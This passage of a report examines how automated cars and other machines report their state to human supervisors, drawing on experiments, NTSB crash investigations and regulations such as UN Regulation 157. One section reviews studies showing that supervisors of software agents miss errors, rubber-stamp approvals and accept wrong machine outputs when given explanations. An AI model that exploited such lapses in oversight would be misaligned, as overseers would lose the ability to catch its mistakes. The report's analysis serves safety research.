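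Software chose the confidence level for some participants from 100 simulated trips, using the outcome score from Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, and chose it at random for others. Teams failed significantly less often with the computed forecasts than with none. Participants also aborted more tasks when they had a forecast, which may explain part of the improvement, since an aborted task did not count as a failure. Aborting could still be a good decision, because participants earned a bonus of 5 points for reaching the goal, 2 for aborting and none for failing. If the robot did all the driving, aborting earned more on average when the chance of failure was above 60 per cent.

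To measure reliance, Conlon and colleagues compared the robot's moves with the person's:

control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) / (robot's moves + person's moves)

If the robot makes 30 moves and the person makes 10, the result is 0.5. People drove more themselves after a low-confidence forecast, and they tended to follow the forecast whether or not it was accurate. Conlon and colleagues left the random forecasts out of their comparison of failures, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a bad forecast does. Trust ratings hardly differed between computed forecasts and no forecasts, although people's behaviour did.

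Conlon and colleagues also cite earlier work by Israelsen, who tested an autonomous system's self-confidence reports on people supervising it. In the preliminary results, both trust and performance improved.

Conditions can change after the robot leaves, which can make the forecast misleading. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) presents software that recalculates confidence when the robot's situation differs too much from what its model predicted. Recalculating improved performance in a delivery task, but the researchers had not yet tested the software with human supervisors.

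### Trained crews in nuclear control rooms

Many of these participants were online volunteers with a few minutes' practice. Experienced operators might make better use of information about a machine, or need less of it. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator.

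In the first two experiments, the displays showed what automatic controllers, interlocks (devices that block an action under unsafe conditions) and protection systems were doing to individual plant components. Crews performed better with this information. In the third experiment, automation carried out whole operating procedures and had its own displays, but the benefit did not appear again. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the principle to this kind of automation.

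A learned driving controller seems closer to the third case, because it chooses a series of actions rather than only holding one quantity steady. But the display changed along with the automation, so either could explain the different result. It may be easier to show that an interlock has blocked a valve than to show why a procedure is at its current step.

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, reviewed tests of a prominent military framework that prescribes what an automated agent should display to keep people aware of the situation. Task performance and trust improved in some experiments but not in others, and situation awareness improved little or not at all. The displays differed so much between experiments that the results were hard to combine. Skraaning and colleagues concluded that the framework lacked sufficient support.

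They also argue that some automation should stay invisible. Electronic stability control corrects a skid without giving the driver details, and explaining each correction would be unlikely to improve it. Their counterexample is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers hid a flight-control function because they assumed it would never need the pilots' help. When a faulty sensor triggered it, pilots could not understand what it was doing. A learned controller that still needs a person in difficult situations is a poor candidate for hiding.

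Results from other trained staff are more encouraging. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, tested 34 ship navigators with an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Displays that showed more of the system's reasoning improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload. However, the navigators only had to interpret the system's information, which is less demanding than taking over a ship unexpectedly. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found that people used automation more accurately with more transparent displays, but that letting them choose the level of detail gave no further improvement.

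### Accepting the machine's mistakes

Explanations can also lead people not to intervene when a machine is failing. *Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations made people accept more of a machine's recommendations, both correct and incorrect, without improving how well the person and machine performed together.

Counting correct decisions can hide the harm. Suppose a controller is about to act wrongly in 100 of 1,000 situations. Explanations raise the share of correct actions that the supervisor accepts from 80 to 90 per cent, and the share of wrong ones from 40 to 55 per cent. Let each takeover cost 1 point and each missed failure 20:

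| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Needless takeovers | 180 | 90 |
| Failures stopped | 60 | 45 |
| Failures missed | 40 | 55 |
| Correct decisions | 780 | 855 |
| Total cost | 1,040 | 1,235 |

The supervisor makes more correct decisions, but the outcome is worse. This effect gets harder to notice as failures become rarer, because the supervisor's record then depends almost entirely on accepting correct actions.

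The most recent experiments involve software agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking such an agent. People using a display that listed and summarised the agent's steps missed small errors with serious consequences. The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

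*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, found that their supervision often lapsed without their noticing. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe some of the pressures behind such lapses. Agents produce steps faster than anyone can review them, and repeated requests for approval lead people to stop reading what they approve. The paper also cites research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) nevertheless supports showing the plan before the agent starts. Both can be right, since a plan lets the supervisor object early but helps them check later actions only if the agent follows it.

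Software agents are a loose comparison for a car because their users can usually stop and reread, but there is also some evidence from robots. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), people tended to believe a healthcare robot when it contradicted a person's memory, whether its transparency was low or high. Conlon and colleagues' participants similarly followed random forecasts. But passengers in Kaufman and Kirsh's driving study relied less on a car whose explanations contained errors, probably in large part because they could compare the explanations with the road. A false explanation is likely to reduce reliance if people recognise it as false and increase it otherwise.

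One remedy is to give people information they can check and let them judge for themselves. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of help for people checking factual claims. The kinds that helped most when the machine was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Showing only the evidence, alongside search results, improved accuracy when the machine was right without reducing it when the machine was wrong. Participants were not controlling a vehicle, but Woide and colleagues' bird's-eye display worked similarly by letting drivers compare the car's view of oncoming traffic with what they later saw.

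### Explaining before and after operation

These results are relevant to Miller's argument that overloaded operators have to learn about a machine in training and debriefing, not from a live display. On this view, supervisors must already understand the machine well enough to act without waiting for an explanation.

The experiments give Miller some support. Both sets of driving examples improved people's judgements before any drive began, and the software-agent studies suggest that a live record of a machine's steps is a poor way to catch its mistakes. But neither driving experiment included a sudden handover.

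If a car's network has learned to ignore stationary vehicles on motorways, and engineers know about the fault, they can demonstrate it to drivers during training. A driver who later sees a stopped lorry ahead then knows to brake, even though the car has issued no takeover request. Training works better than a live report in this case because the controller cannot report a lorry it has not detected.

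Training can't include a fault that nobody knows about. Huang and colleagues drew their critical situations from 10,000 time steps of driving. A situation that arises independently once in 100,000 steps has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in such a recording. Even if it appears, a network that treats stationary vehicles as background will probably not rank it as critical. The driver would have to notice that stopped vehicles were missing from the list, the kind of gap that people in the Pong experiment mostly overlooked.

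A debriefing is too late to help that driver, but it can help everyone else who uses the same software. Engineers can replay the drive with the lorry removed from the images to find out whether the network ever responded to it. They can then cover the fault in training for other drivers or for the remote staff who assist driverless cars.

Control-room researchers are studying failures of this kind. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists cases in which automation works as designed but outside the conditions it was designed for, or hides a fault in the plant while working toward its programmed goals. Skraaning's group puts individual operators through such failures in a simulator and tests what might help them.

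For an unknown fault, the driver still needs a display to check during the drive. A simple picture of the vehicles the car has detected might be enough. A driver who sees a lorry through the windscreen but not on the screen has a reason to brake, even without an explanation of what went wrong. This works only if the controller uses the detections it displays. Openpilot's steering, by contrast, ignores the lane lines shown on the driver's screen.

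## Crash investigations: what the machine registered and what the person was told

A display of surrounding vehicles helps a driver only if the car detects those vehicles and the driver looks at the display. After a crash, investigators can check both conditions by comparing the car's record with the messages it gave the person inside. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has done this for an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 and for two Fords that hit stopped vehicles in 2024.

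### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo carrying Uber's experimental driving system was travelling at about 72 km/h in Tempe, Arizona, while a woman pushed a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The car hit her at 63 km/h and killed her. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the employee's phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She last looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it.

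The system had detected the woman well before that. It tracked objects with radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted each object's path from its label and earlier positions. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. The table combines the timeline in the final report with the one in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document from the same investigation.

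| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Planned action | Message to operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path | Continue | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary; not in the car's path | Continue | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's path | Continue | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | Continue | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | Slow for a planned right turn (from 3.6) | None |
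| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's path | Slow for the turn | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left | Slow for the turn | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary; partly in the car's lane | Steer around it to the right | None |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Hold back braking for 1 second | None |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Slow down gradually | Alarm sounds |
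| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel | |

The woman was walking across the lanes the whole time, but the software discarded her earlier positions whenever her label changed, so it treated her as a new object with no direction of travel. It predicted that anything labelled "other" would stay where it was, and that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Its built-in predictions did not include pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so even with the correct label it could have predicted her path only after tracking her under that label for a while.

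The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and began what Uber called action suppression. It held back braking for 1 second, or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. Uber added it because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

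If the hazard was still there after the delay, the car braked, provided it could avoid a collision within those limits. If it could not, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually. In Tempe that alarm came when the car was about 3.5 metres from the woman. The delay was partly meant to give the operator time to act, but the car gave no signal when the delay began.

### What a perfect self-report would have contained

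Suppose the car could have announced its internal state accurately and without delay, either giving only the current label and path or including the label's recent history. The last column below gives a rough estimate of how long the operator would then have had to start braking and still stop short of the woman. It assumes immediate full braking at 9 m/s², the rate that police measured for that car and road.

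| Seconds before impact | Current label and path only | With the label's history | Time left to start braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | "Vehicle on left, not in path." | The same | 4.3 s |
| 4.2 | "Stopped vehicle on left, not in path." | "Object on left. Cannot identify it." | 2.9 s |
| 2.6 | "Stopped bicycle on left, not in path." | "Object on left. Still cannot identify it." | 1.3 s |
| 1.5 | "Unknown object partly in lane. Steering around it." | "Unidentified object now entering lane." | 0.3 s |
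| 1.2 | "Bicycle in path. Braking withheld." | The same | 0.1 s |

The NTSB allowed somewhat less time, 3.5 seconds from the first detection, apparently because it subtracted the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop.

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, a report of the current label would have accurately conveyed the software's classification, but that classification was wrong about what was on the road. The report would also have reassured the operator, giving them less reason to look up. By the time it became alarming, no one could have reacted quickly enough.

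The label's history would have been more useful. By 4.2 seconds before impact the label had changed twice, which was good evidence that the system had not reliably identified what it was tracking. A tone at that moment would have left the operator 2.9 seconds, and speaking the six words in the table would have taken up 2.4 of them. About 19 minutes earlier, the car had alerted her that the automation was disengaging, and the NTSB found that she took control 3 seconds later. A warning based on the changing labels might therefore have prevented the crash, or at least reduced the speed of the impact.

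The system recorded the changing labels, but no rule required it to warn anyone about them. Such a rule would not have been hard to write. The detector in *Rewind-IL* does something similar for robot arms by comparing each new plan with the previous one.

False alarms would have been the main difficulty. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. If an object's label changed twice on one trip in ten, the rule would have produced 5,000 warnings on the route for one fatal crash. If the car had instead slowed slightly whenever an unidentified object was near the lane, each false alarm would have been much less disruptive.

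The Volvo's simpler factory system, which combined a collision warning with automatic emergency braking, might have done more to prevent the crash than any self-report, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the factory warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes came on at 1.4 seconds. Even with no response from the driver, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 16 km/h in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done worse.

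Uber later removed the 1-second delay, kept each object's earlier positions when its label changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that alerts operators who look away for several seconds. In the company's simulation, the revised software began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, so the operator would not have needed a message.

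### The BlueCruise crashes

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes eight days apart. Both involved 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways but requires them to watch the road. In San Antonio, Texas, one of the cars hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane and killed the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia, the other hit a Hyundai whose driver had apparently stopped to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota. Both of those drivers died. Neither Ford braked or swerved before impact.

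| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 120 km/h | 117 km/h |
| First recorded detection of the stopped vehicle | No record | 0.4 s before impact |
| Collision warning | No record | Requested in the last 0.2 s; may not have sounded |
| Alerts to look at the road | 29 s and 8 s before impact | 26 s before impact |
| Driver monitor's rating in the last 5 s | Attentive | Attentive |
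| Driver's likely distraction | Navigation screen | Phone |

The Philadelphia car recorded the last 2 seconds before the crash. It first registered a moving vehicle ahead and to the right, probably a car that had just swerved around the Hyundai. The next six readings, covering about a second, showed nothing. At 0.4 seconds before the crash, the combined radar and camera data showed a stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead, but with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and automatic braking required a 5. The camera alone never registered a threat.

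Long before either crash, Ford had also designed the cruise control in BlueCruise not to slow for stationary vehicles at speeds above 105 km/h, meaning those the sensors had never registered as moving. Ford was concerned that the car would mistake signs and bridges for vehicles and brake suddenly in traffic. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but did not mention this limit.

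Engineers wrote this behaviour into the software, so reporting it would not have required anyone to interpret a neural network. The car measures its own speed and could have displayed "Cruise control will not slow for stopped vehicles" whenever it went above 105 km/h. It is uncertain whether the message would have changed what either driver did. The limit may not have directly affected the Philadelphia crash, since the car detected the Hyundai too late for cruise control to help.

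Both cars had a camera that monitored the driver's eyes and head. It issued an alert after the driver looked away from the road for 5 seconds, but any look at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds restarted the count. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2, and repeat this indefinitely without an alert. That driver would spend 96 per cent of the time looking away and, at 120 km/h, would travel 160 metres each time.

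The San Antonio driver similarly alternated between the navigation screen and the road in the last few seconds before the crash. He looked at the road for a total of only 0.4 to 1 second of the last 5 (the NTSB gives both figures). The monitor rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

In Philadelphia, the monitor reported the driver as attentive, with high confidence, because her eyes pointed towards the windscreen for the whole 5 seconds. A picture from the same camera, taken 2 seconds before impact, shows her holding what looks like a phone above the steering wheel.

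### Three different failures

These crashes involve three reporting failures, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Failure | Clearest example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The machine registered something but did not report it | The changing labels in Tempe | A rule that turns the record into a warning or a small reduction in speed |
| The machine did not register it | The stopped Hyundai in Philadelphia, until 0.4 seconds before impact | Better detection, or advance notice of what the system cannot handle |
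| The machine sent a message to someone who was not attending | The alerts to look at the road in San Antonio | Monitoring over longer periods, or automatic slowing |

Better explanations of the controller's internal state would mainly help when the machine registered something but did not report it. But in Philadelphia, a faithful report 1 second before impact would have been "no vehicle ahead".

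In San Antonio, the driver apparently responded to the alerts, since the monitor would have escalated its warnings if he had not looked back at the road. But he looked up only briefly, and the alerts did not indicate that a car was stopped ahead. The system had detected that he was distracted and alerted him to look at the road, but seconds later it rated him attentive again, and clearer wording would not have corrected that rating.

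The failures can also occur together. In Tempe the car did not report what it had registered about the woman, and it never identified her as a pedestrian. When it finally sounded its alarm, the operator had only just looked up. The operator had let her attention drift, as research on the out-of-the-loop problem would predict, and Uber had done little to prevent it.

Sometimes investigators can't tell which failure occurred. The main BlueCruise module in the San Antonio car saved no data from the crash. Ford suggested that a loss of electrical power was the cause, although the car's hazard lights were flashing afterwards. The car may have missed the Honda entirely or detected it with too little confidence to act. Data from other modules show only that the car never requested automatic braking.

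Partly for this reason, the NTSB recommended that US regulators require cars with such systems to record alerts, faults and whether the automation was on. It made five other new recommendations:

- cars should automatically notify their manufacturer of serious crashes
- regulators should require driver monitoring that limits disengagement and misuse
- Ford's monitoring should count repeated short distractions and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it
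- BlueCruise should operate only with automatic emergency braking switched on, and with tighter control of speeding
- the US Department of Transportation should issue guidelines on designing around known limitations

None of these would require the car to tell its driver what it has detected or how confident it is. That omission is reasonable for the Philadelphia crash, where the car had nothing to report until it was too late. The Tempe crash is a better argument for such a requirement, because there was evidence of trouble more than 4 seconds before impact.

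### Limits of the crash evidence

Investigators choose cases because someone died, so crash reports leave out the trips on which a label changed and no crash followed, or a warning came in time. These reports can show that a reporting failure is possible and how it unfolded, but not how often it happens.

The NTSB concluded that the US road safety regulator's database probably misses many crashes, so dividing its counts by the number of cars on the road would not give a meaningful comparison between companies. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes involving Level 2 systems to the regulator, while Tesla reported 2,439, about 85 per cent of the total. Tesla's cars automatically send the company data that identify most of the crashes it reports, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum.

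Each crash also had other causes. The Tempe pedestrian had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, and the operator was watching her phone against company rules. In San Antonio, the driver of the stopped Honda had roughly four times the alcohol level at which Texas presumes intoxication. The Ford driver in Philadelphia probably had a blood alcohol level about twice the legal limit, and she was driving about 44 km/h over the speed limit in a work zone. A better message might have made no difference to her. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to respond in Tempe, and that both Ford drivers had adequate opportunity to respond.

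These systems were also only partly learned. The labels in Tempe probably came from trained classifiers, but engineers wrote the rules that discarded the woman's earlier positions and delayed the braking. Ford's engineers chose the 105 km/h limit and the confidence needed for automatic braking. Faults in written rules are easier to find and correct than faults spread across a network's weights.

The same design let investigators work out what Uber's software had registered at each moment in the Tempe timeline, because the software stored a label and a predicted path for every object it tracked. An end-to-end network doesn't have to produce either. After a similar crash, investigators might have only the camera images and the steering and braking commands, and would need probes and intervention tests to find out whether the network had registered the pedestrian.

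## What systems in service report and what rules require

The Tempe car was a prototype, and BlueCruise requires its driver to watch the road. Mercedes-Benz's DRIVE PILOT, a Level 3 system, lets the driver watch a film, so its driver depends much more on what the car displays at handover. The *S-Class DRIVE PILOT Supplement* (2024), part of the American owner's manual, describes these displays in detail. The system follows other traffic on approved divided highways at up to 65 km/h and does not change lanes.

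### What an eyes-off Mercedes displays

Lights on the steering wheel glow turquoise while the system drives, turn yellow when the approved stretch is about to end, and pulse red when the driver has to take over. The car adds sounds and text:

| Moment | What the driver sees or hears | Cause shown |
|---|---|---|
| The driver presses the button, but the system is not ready | A message | Yes |
| A known event is coming up, such as a tunnel | A message, then a yellow light and the remaining distance | That the route requires it |
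| Sudden takeover request | A red light, a repeating tone and "Take full control of vehicle!" | No |
| No response within 10 seconds | The same words, plus "Emergency stop initiated" | No |

If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the tones speed up and the seat belt gives a warning tug. After 10 seconds at most, the car brakes briefly as a last warning, switches on its hazard lights and stops. At 65 km/h it covers about 180 metres in those 10 seconds.

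Of the three things a report could contain, systems in service mostly show the driver the controller's condition, which is whether the automation is active, about to end or ending now. The only road information they show is the distance to known events and a picture of the vehicle ahead, with the gap to it marked in red during a takeover request.

The system gives no reason for a sudden request. The manual explains the message by saying that the system has "reached its system limits", and refers the reader to a list of 20 situations, including a dirty camera, an accident on the road, a pedestrian near the lane and a roof rack. The message is the same whether the cause is a pedestrian, which calls for immediate braking, or a roof rack, which calls for no particular action.

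Leaving the reason out of a handover request is probably right when time is short, since hearing it did not help people notice more in the experiment by Colley and colleagues. Failing to mention a pedestrian is harder to defend, because "Pedestrian ahead" takes only two words and the car has already detected the pedestrian if one triggered the request.

Mercedes gives drivers reasons when there is no time pressure. For example, a driver who tries to switch the system on may learn that the windscreen is fogged or that the seat is too far from the pedals, and can fix either problem.

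The cause stated in a system's message can be wrong. One production car can display "Temporarily Unavailable Sensors Dirty". Its manual lists possible causes including dirt, damage, heavy rain and a long drive without other traffic, for instance in a desert. The software presumably can't distinguish a blocked sensor from one with nothing to detect, so a driver in the desert might stop to clean a sensor that is already clean. Failure-mode clustering has the same labelling problem.

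The manual also warns that in rare cases the system may not react when another road user touches the car, so it may not issue a request.

### Reasons stored for the workshop

A car sometimes records a more specific cause for a warning than it shows the driver. A Mercedes-Benz service bulletin (2026) describes cars with supervised assistance that displayed a warning at every start after a software update. The warning stated that assistance functions were limited and that the manual had more information. The control unit had stored a fault code for implausible data from the head unit, the computer behind the central screen.

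The fault code would not have helped anyone drive, so it makes sense to keep it for technicians. The code exists because engineers wrote a check for that particular fault. They cannot write a similar check for "the network mistook a lorry for a bridge", because software that could recognise the mistake could also correct it.

Technicians may have to search for the cause too. For one DRIVE PILOT message, Mercedes-Benz (2024) told workshops to check whether the short-range radars had finished calibrating, then go through the activation conditions in the manual, and open a case with the company if the message remained.

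Another bulletin, from Mercedes-Benz (2026), describes messages that assistance is unavailable for a few seconds as "expected and normal" and says there is no need to open a case. That saves workshops pointless work. But drivers who often see a harmless message have good reason to ignore the next one, and the company's case files will understate how often such messages appear.

### UN Regulation 157

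The main international rule for Level 3 cars is the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It calls the takeover request a "transition demand" and the fallback a "minimum risk manoeuvre". The version in force since January 2023 sets out this sequence:

1. The system issues the request with a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and continues driving.
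2. Within 4 seconds it escalates the request, adding vibration if it has not already done so.
3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, it may start the fallback no earlier than 10 seconds after the request. After a severe failure it may start immediately.
4. It brings the car to a stop, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s², with the hazard lights on.

For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres a second, the car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 163 to stop at 4 m/s². The request must come at least 524 metres ahead, unless the car slows earlier.

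For an unexpected event, the system must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem, which may leave much less time. A car approved for 130 km/h has to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead. At that speed it covers 150 metres in 4.2 seconds, so the driver would not get 10 seconds' notice of a wreck first detected at that range.

Regulation 157 handles this by making the car responsible for stopping, whether or not the driver has looked up, whereas in the BMW experiment the driver had to deal with the crashed vehicle. The system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it operates. Braking from 130 km/h at 5 m/s² takes 130 metres, which just fits within the 150 metres. Making the car responsible is close to what Bainbridge wanted for fast failures, although it works only if the car detects the stationary vehicle.

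When it asks the driver to take over, the car must display a picture of hands and a steering wheel, or something equally clear, and may add explanatory text. It must also immediately shut off films and other entertainment on its own screens, which may do more for the driver's awareness than any text.

Yet the car's data recorder must store each takeover request under one of eight causes: a planned event, an unplanned event, an unavailable driver, an absent or unbelted driver, a system failure, or the driver's use of the brake, the accelerator or the indicator. "Unplanned event" covers roadworks, bad weather, an emergency vehicle and a load fallen from a lorry. No category covers the controller's uncertainty about what its sensors detected.

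The regulation requires the software to keep checking its own detection range, a measure similar to confidence, and to lower its maximum speed when that range shrinks. It does not require the car to display its confidence. Under the regulation's table, a system that can detect objects only 60 metres ahead should go no faster than 80 km/h. A driver could understand the message "Seeing 60 metres, limited to 80" much more easily than a percentage, although detection range describes only the sensors and does not cover what a network does with their images.

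### China, the European Union and the new global rules

China's first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (Internet Info Agency, 2026) reports that the standard requires a system to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive person. A Level 3 car must also monitor whether its driver is ready to take over. Manufacturers must explain the system's limits and the user's changing role in manuals, on websites or on the car's screen. The standard also regulates the signals for ready, active and exit states, according to the Chinese newspaper report *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026).

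Neither account mentions a duty to tell the driver the reason for a particular takeover or to give a measure of confidence. The duty to explain limits in advance may be more useful, since it could cover faults the car can't detect while driving. For instance, Ford's manual did not mention that BlueCruise's cruise control ignored stationary vehicles at high speed.

The EU AI Act has the most demanding language on explanation, but very little of it applies directly to cars. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk AI to supply instructions covering accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, the system's ability to explain its output. Article 14 requires a design that lets overseers understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stop it. Article 2 exempts vehicles approved under EU vehicle-safety law from these duties, though lawmakers must take the duties into account when they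 write new vehicle rules. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets detailed requirements for driverless vehicles.

| Rule | Status signal | Reason | Measure of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Required | Optional for the driver, required in the recorder | Not required on the display |
| GB 44721-2026 | Required | None mentioned in the two accounts | None mentioned in the two accounts |
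| EU AI Act, where it applies | No particular signal | Information for interpreting the output | Accuracy figures in the instructions |

Newer rules leave more to the manufacturer. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, quotes a requirement for immediate feedback on whether the user has succeeded in switching a feature on, but says the draft sets no numerical performance requirements.

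The rules rely mainly on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe enough) and monitoring in service, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. A company could therefore test its messages on real drivers with real failures, or only argue in its safety case that a red light is enough.

Regulators have only begun to address learned controllers specifically. The unofficial guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) lists six Chinese drafts on AI in vehicles, open for comment until 10 December 2026. One covers how to develop end-to-end driving models and another how to test them. Both would be voluntary guidance.

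### When a driverless taxi asks a question

The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles. A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat to take over, but it can get help through remote assistance, in which the software keeps control and sends a question to a person at a desk. For example, it might send pictures of traffic cones with the question "Is the left lane closed?" The software then uses the person's answer to plan its own path.

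Answering a vehicle's question differs from remote driving, in which the person operates the vehicle. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* notes that a Chongqing law in force since November 2026 expressly includes remote takeover through a cloud platform. Remote driving has the same problems as handover, plus a video delay. Answering a question is much less demanding because the vehicle can slow down or stop while it waits.

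The question is also a useful kind of self-report. "Is the left lane closed?" shows the person what the software can't determine, in words they can check against the picture without knowing how the network works. But the question also steers the person's attention. Suppose a school bus has stopped to let children off, and the vehicle classifies it as a parked lorry and asks whether there is room to pass. The person could correctly answer "yes" even though the vehicle should wait for the children. A better interface would first ask what the object is, or at least display the vehicle's classification beside the picture.

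Remote assistants can also give wrong answers, and one who sees hundreds of harmless questions has the same trouble staying alert as any other supervisor. The vehicle should therefore treat an answer as evidence and not act on it when its own sensors detect a person in the way. It also can't send a question about something it hasn't detected. The stopped Hyundai in Philadelphia would not have prompted a question until 0.4 seconds before the crash.

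Some Chinese cities set a minimum number of remote safety officers. Shanghai requires one for each test or demonstration vehicle by default, but an operator can get approval to have as few as one for every three. Jiangmen requires at least one for every three. Shanghai also requires that someone be sent to an immobilised driverless vehicle within 15 minutes.

A simple queue model shows how waiting time depends on the number of vehicles per person. Suppose each vehicle asks one question an hour, at random, and answering takes a minute on average, with some answers taking far longer than others. A person with 3 vehicles is busy 5 per cent of the time, and a question waits about 3 seconds on average. With 30 vehicles, the person is busy half the time and the average wait is about a minute. Waits would be shorter in a large team sharing the vehicles, since any free member could answer.

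But many questions can have the same cause. If a power cut turns off the traffic lights across a district, every vehicle there may send a question about them at once, and a team sized for normal demand will fall behind. Vehicles that stop to wait for an answer could then block the junctions. Operators need a rule for what a vehicle does when no answer comes, just as Regulation 157 has one for when a driver doesn't respond.

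### The retreat from eyes-off driving

Robotaxi fleets are growing, but the companies that first put eyes-off private cars on the road have been withdrawing them. According to S&P Global, BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series in 2026. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March that demand was too low to make the system profitable, but that BMW would return to it if it became commercially viable. S&P Global expected Mercedes to drop DRIVE PILOT from the updated S-Class and EQS. Stellantis shelved its own programme in 2025, citing cost, complex validation and limited consumer interest.

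Mercedes had also halted its American programme, TimesLIVE reported, because low speeds, restricted conditions and geographic limits kept demand low. It planned an improved version in a few years. In November 2026, Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft* still described both German companies as leaving Level 3 for the time being.

In Germany the systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and for a long time worked only up to 60 km/h, in good weather, on approved motorways. BMW's system also worked in the dark, according to BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series*, while the American DRIVE PILOT manual lists darkness among the conditions that can make the system unavailable. S&P Global lists regular deactivation among the disappointments, and a driver who has to take over every few minutes can't get much work done, even if the takeover messages are clear.

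National law added to the problem. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to Regulation 157, but S&P Global reports that only a few countries, such as Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, have written its extended rules into national law. Manufacturers are also liable while a Level 3 system drives. With a Level 2 system, the driver stays responsible, and the company can offer many of the same features using cheaper sensors.

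None of the three companies gave dangerous handovers as its reason, so the retreat is weak evidence about whether drivers coped with takeover requests. Slow driving in traffic jams would also have tested drivers only lightly. But safety and cost are hard to separate, because the need to hand over safely is one reason for the low speeds, extra sensors and long validation that made these systems hard to sell.

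### Designing the urgent handover out

Some engineers and lawyers would rather eliminate urgent handovers than improve their messages. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Reuters (in a report carried by TimesLIVE) that a Level 3 car must detect that it needs a person, give a warning and keep driving until the person takes over, which he said would take at least 6 seconds and probably much longer. He thinks it makes more sense to offer Level 4, in which the car never depends on a person to reach safety, under conditions broad enough to be useful.

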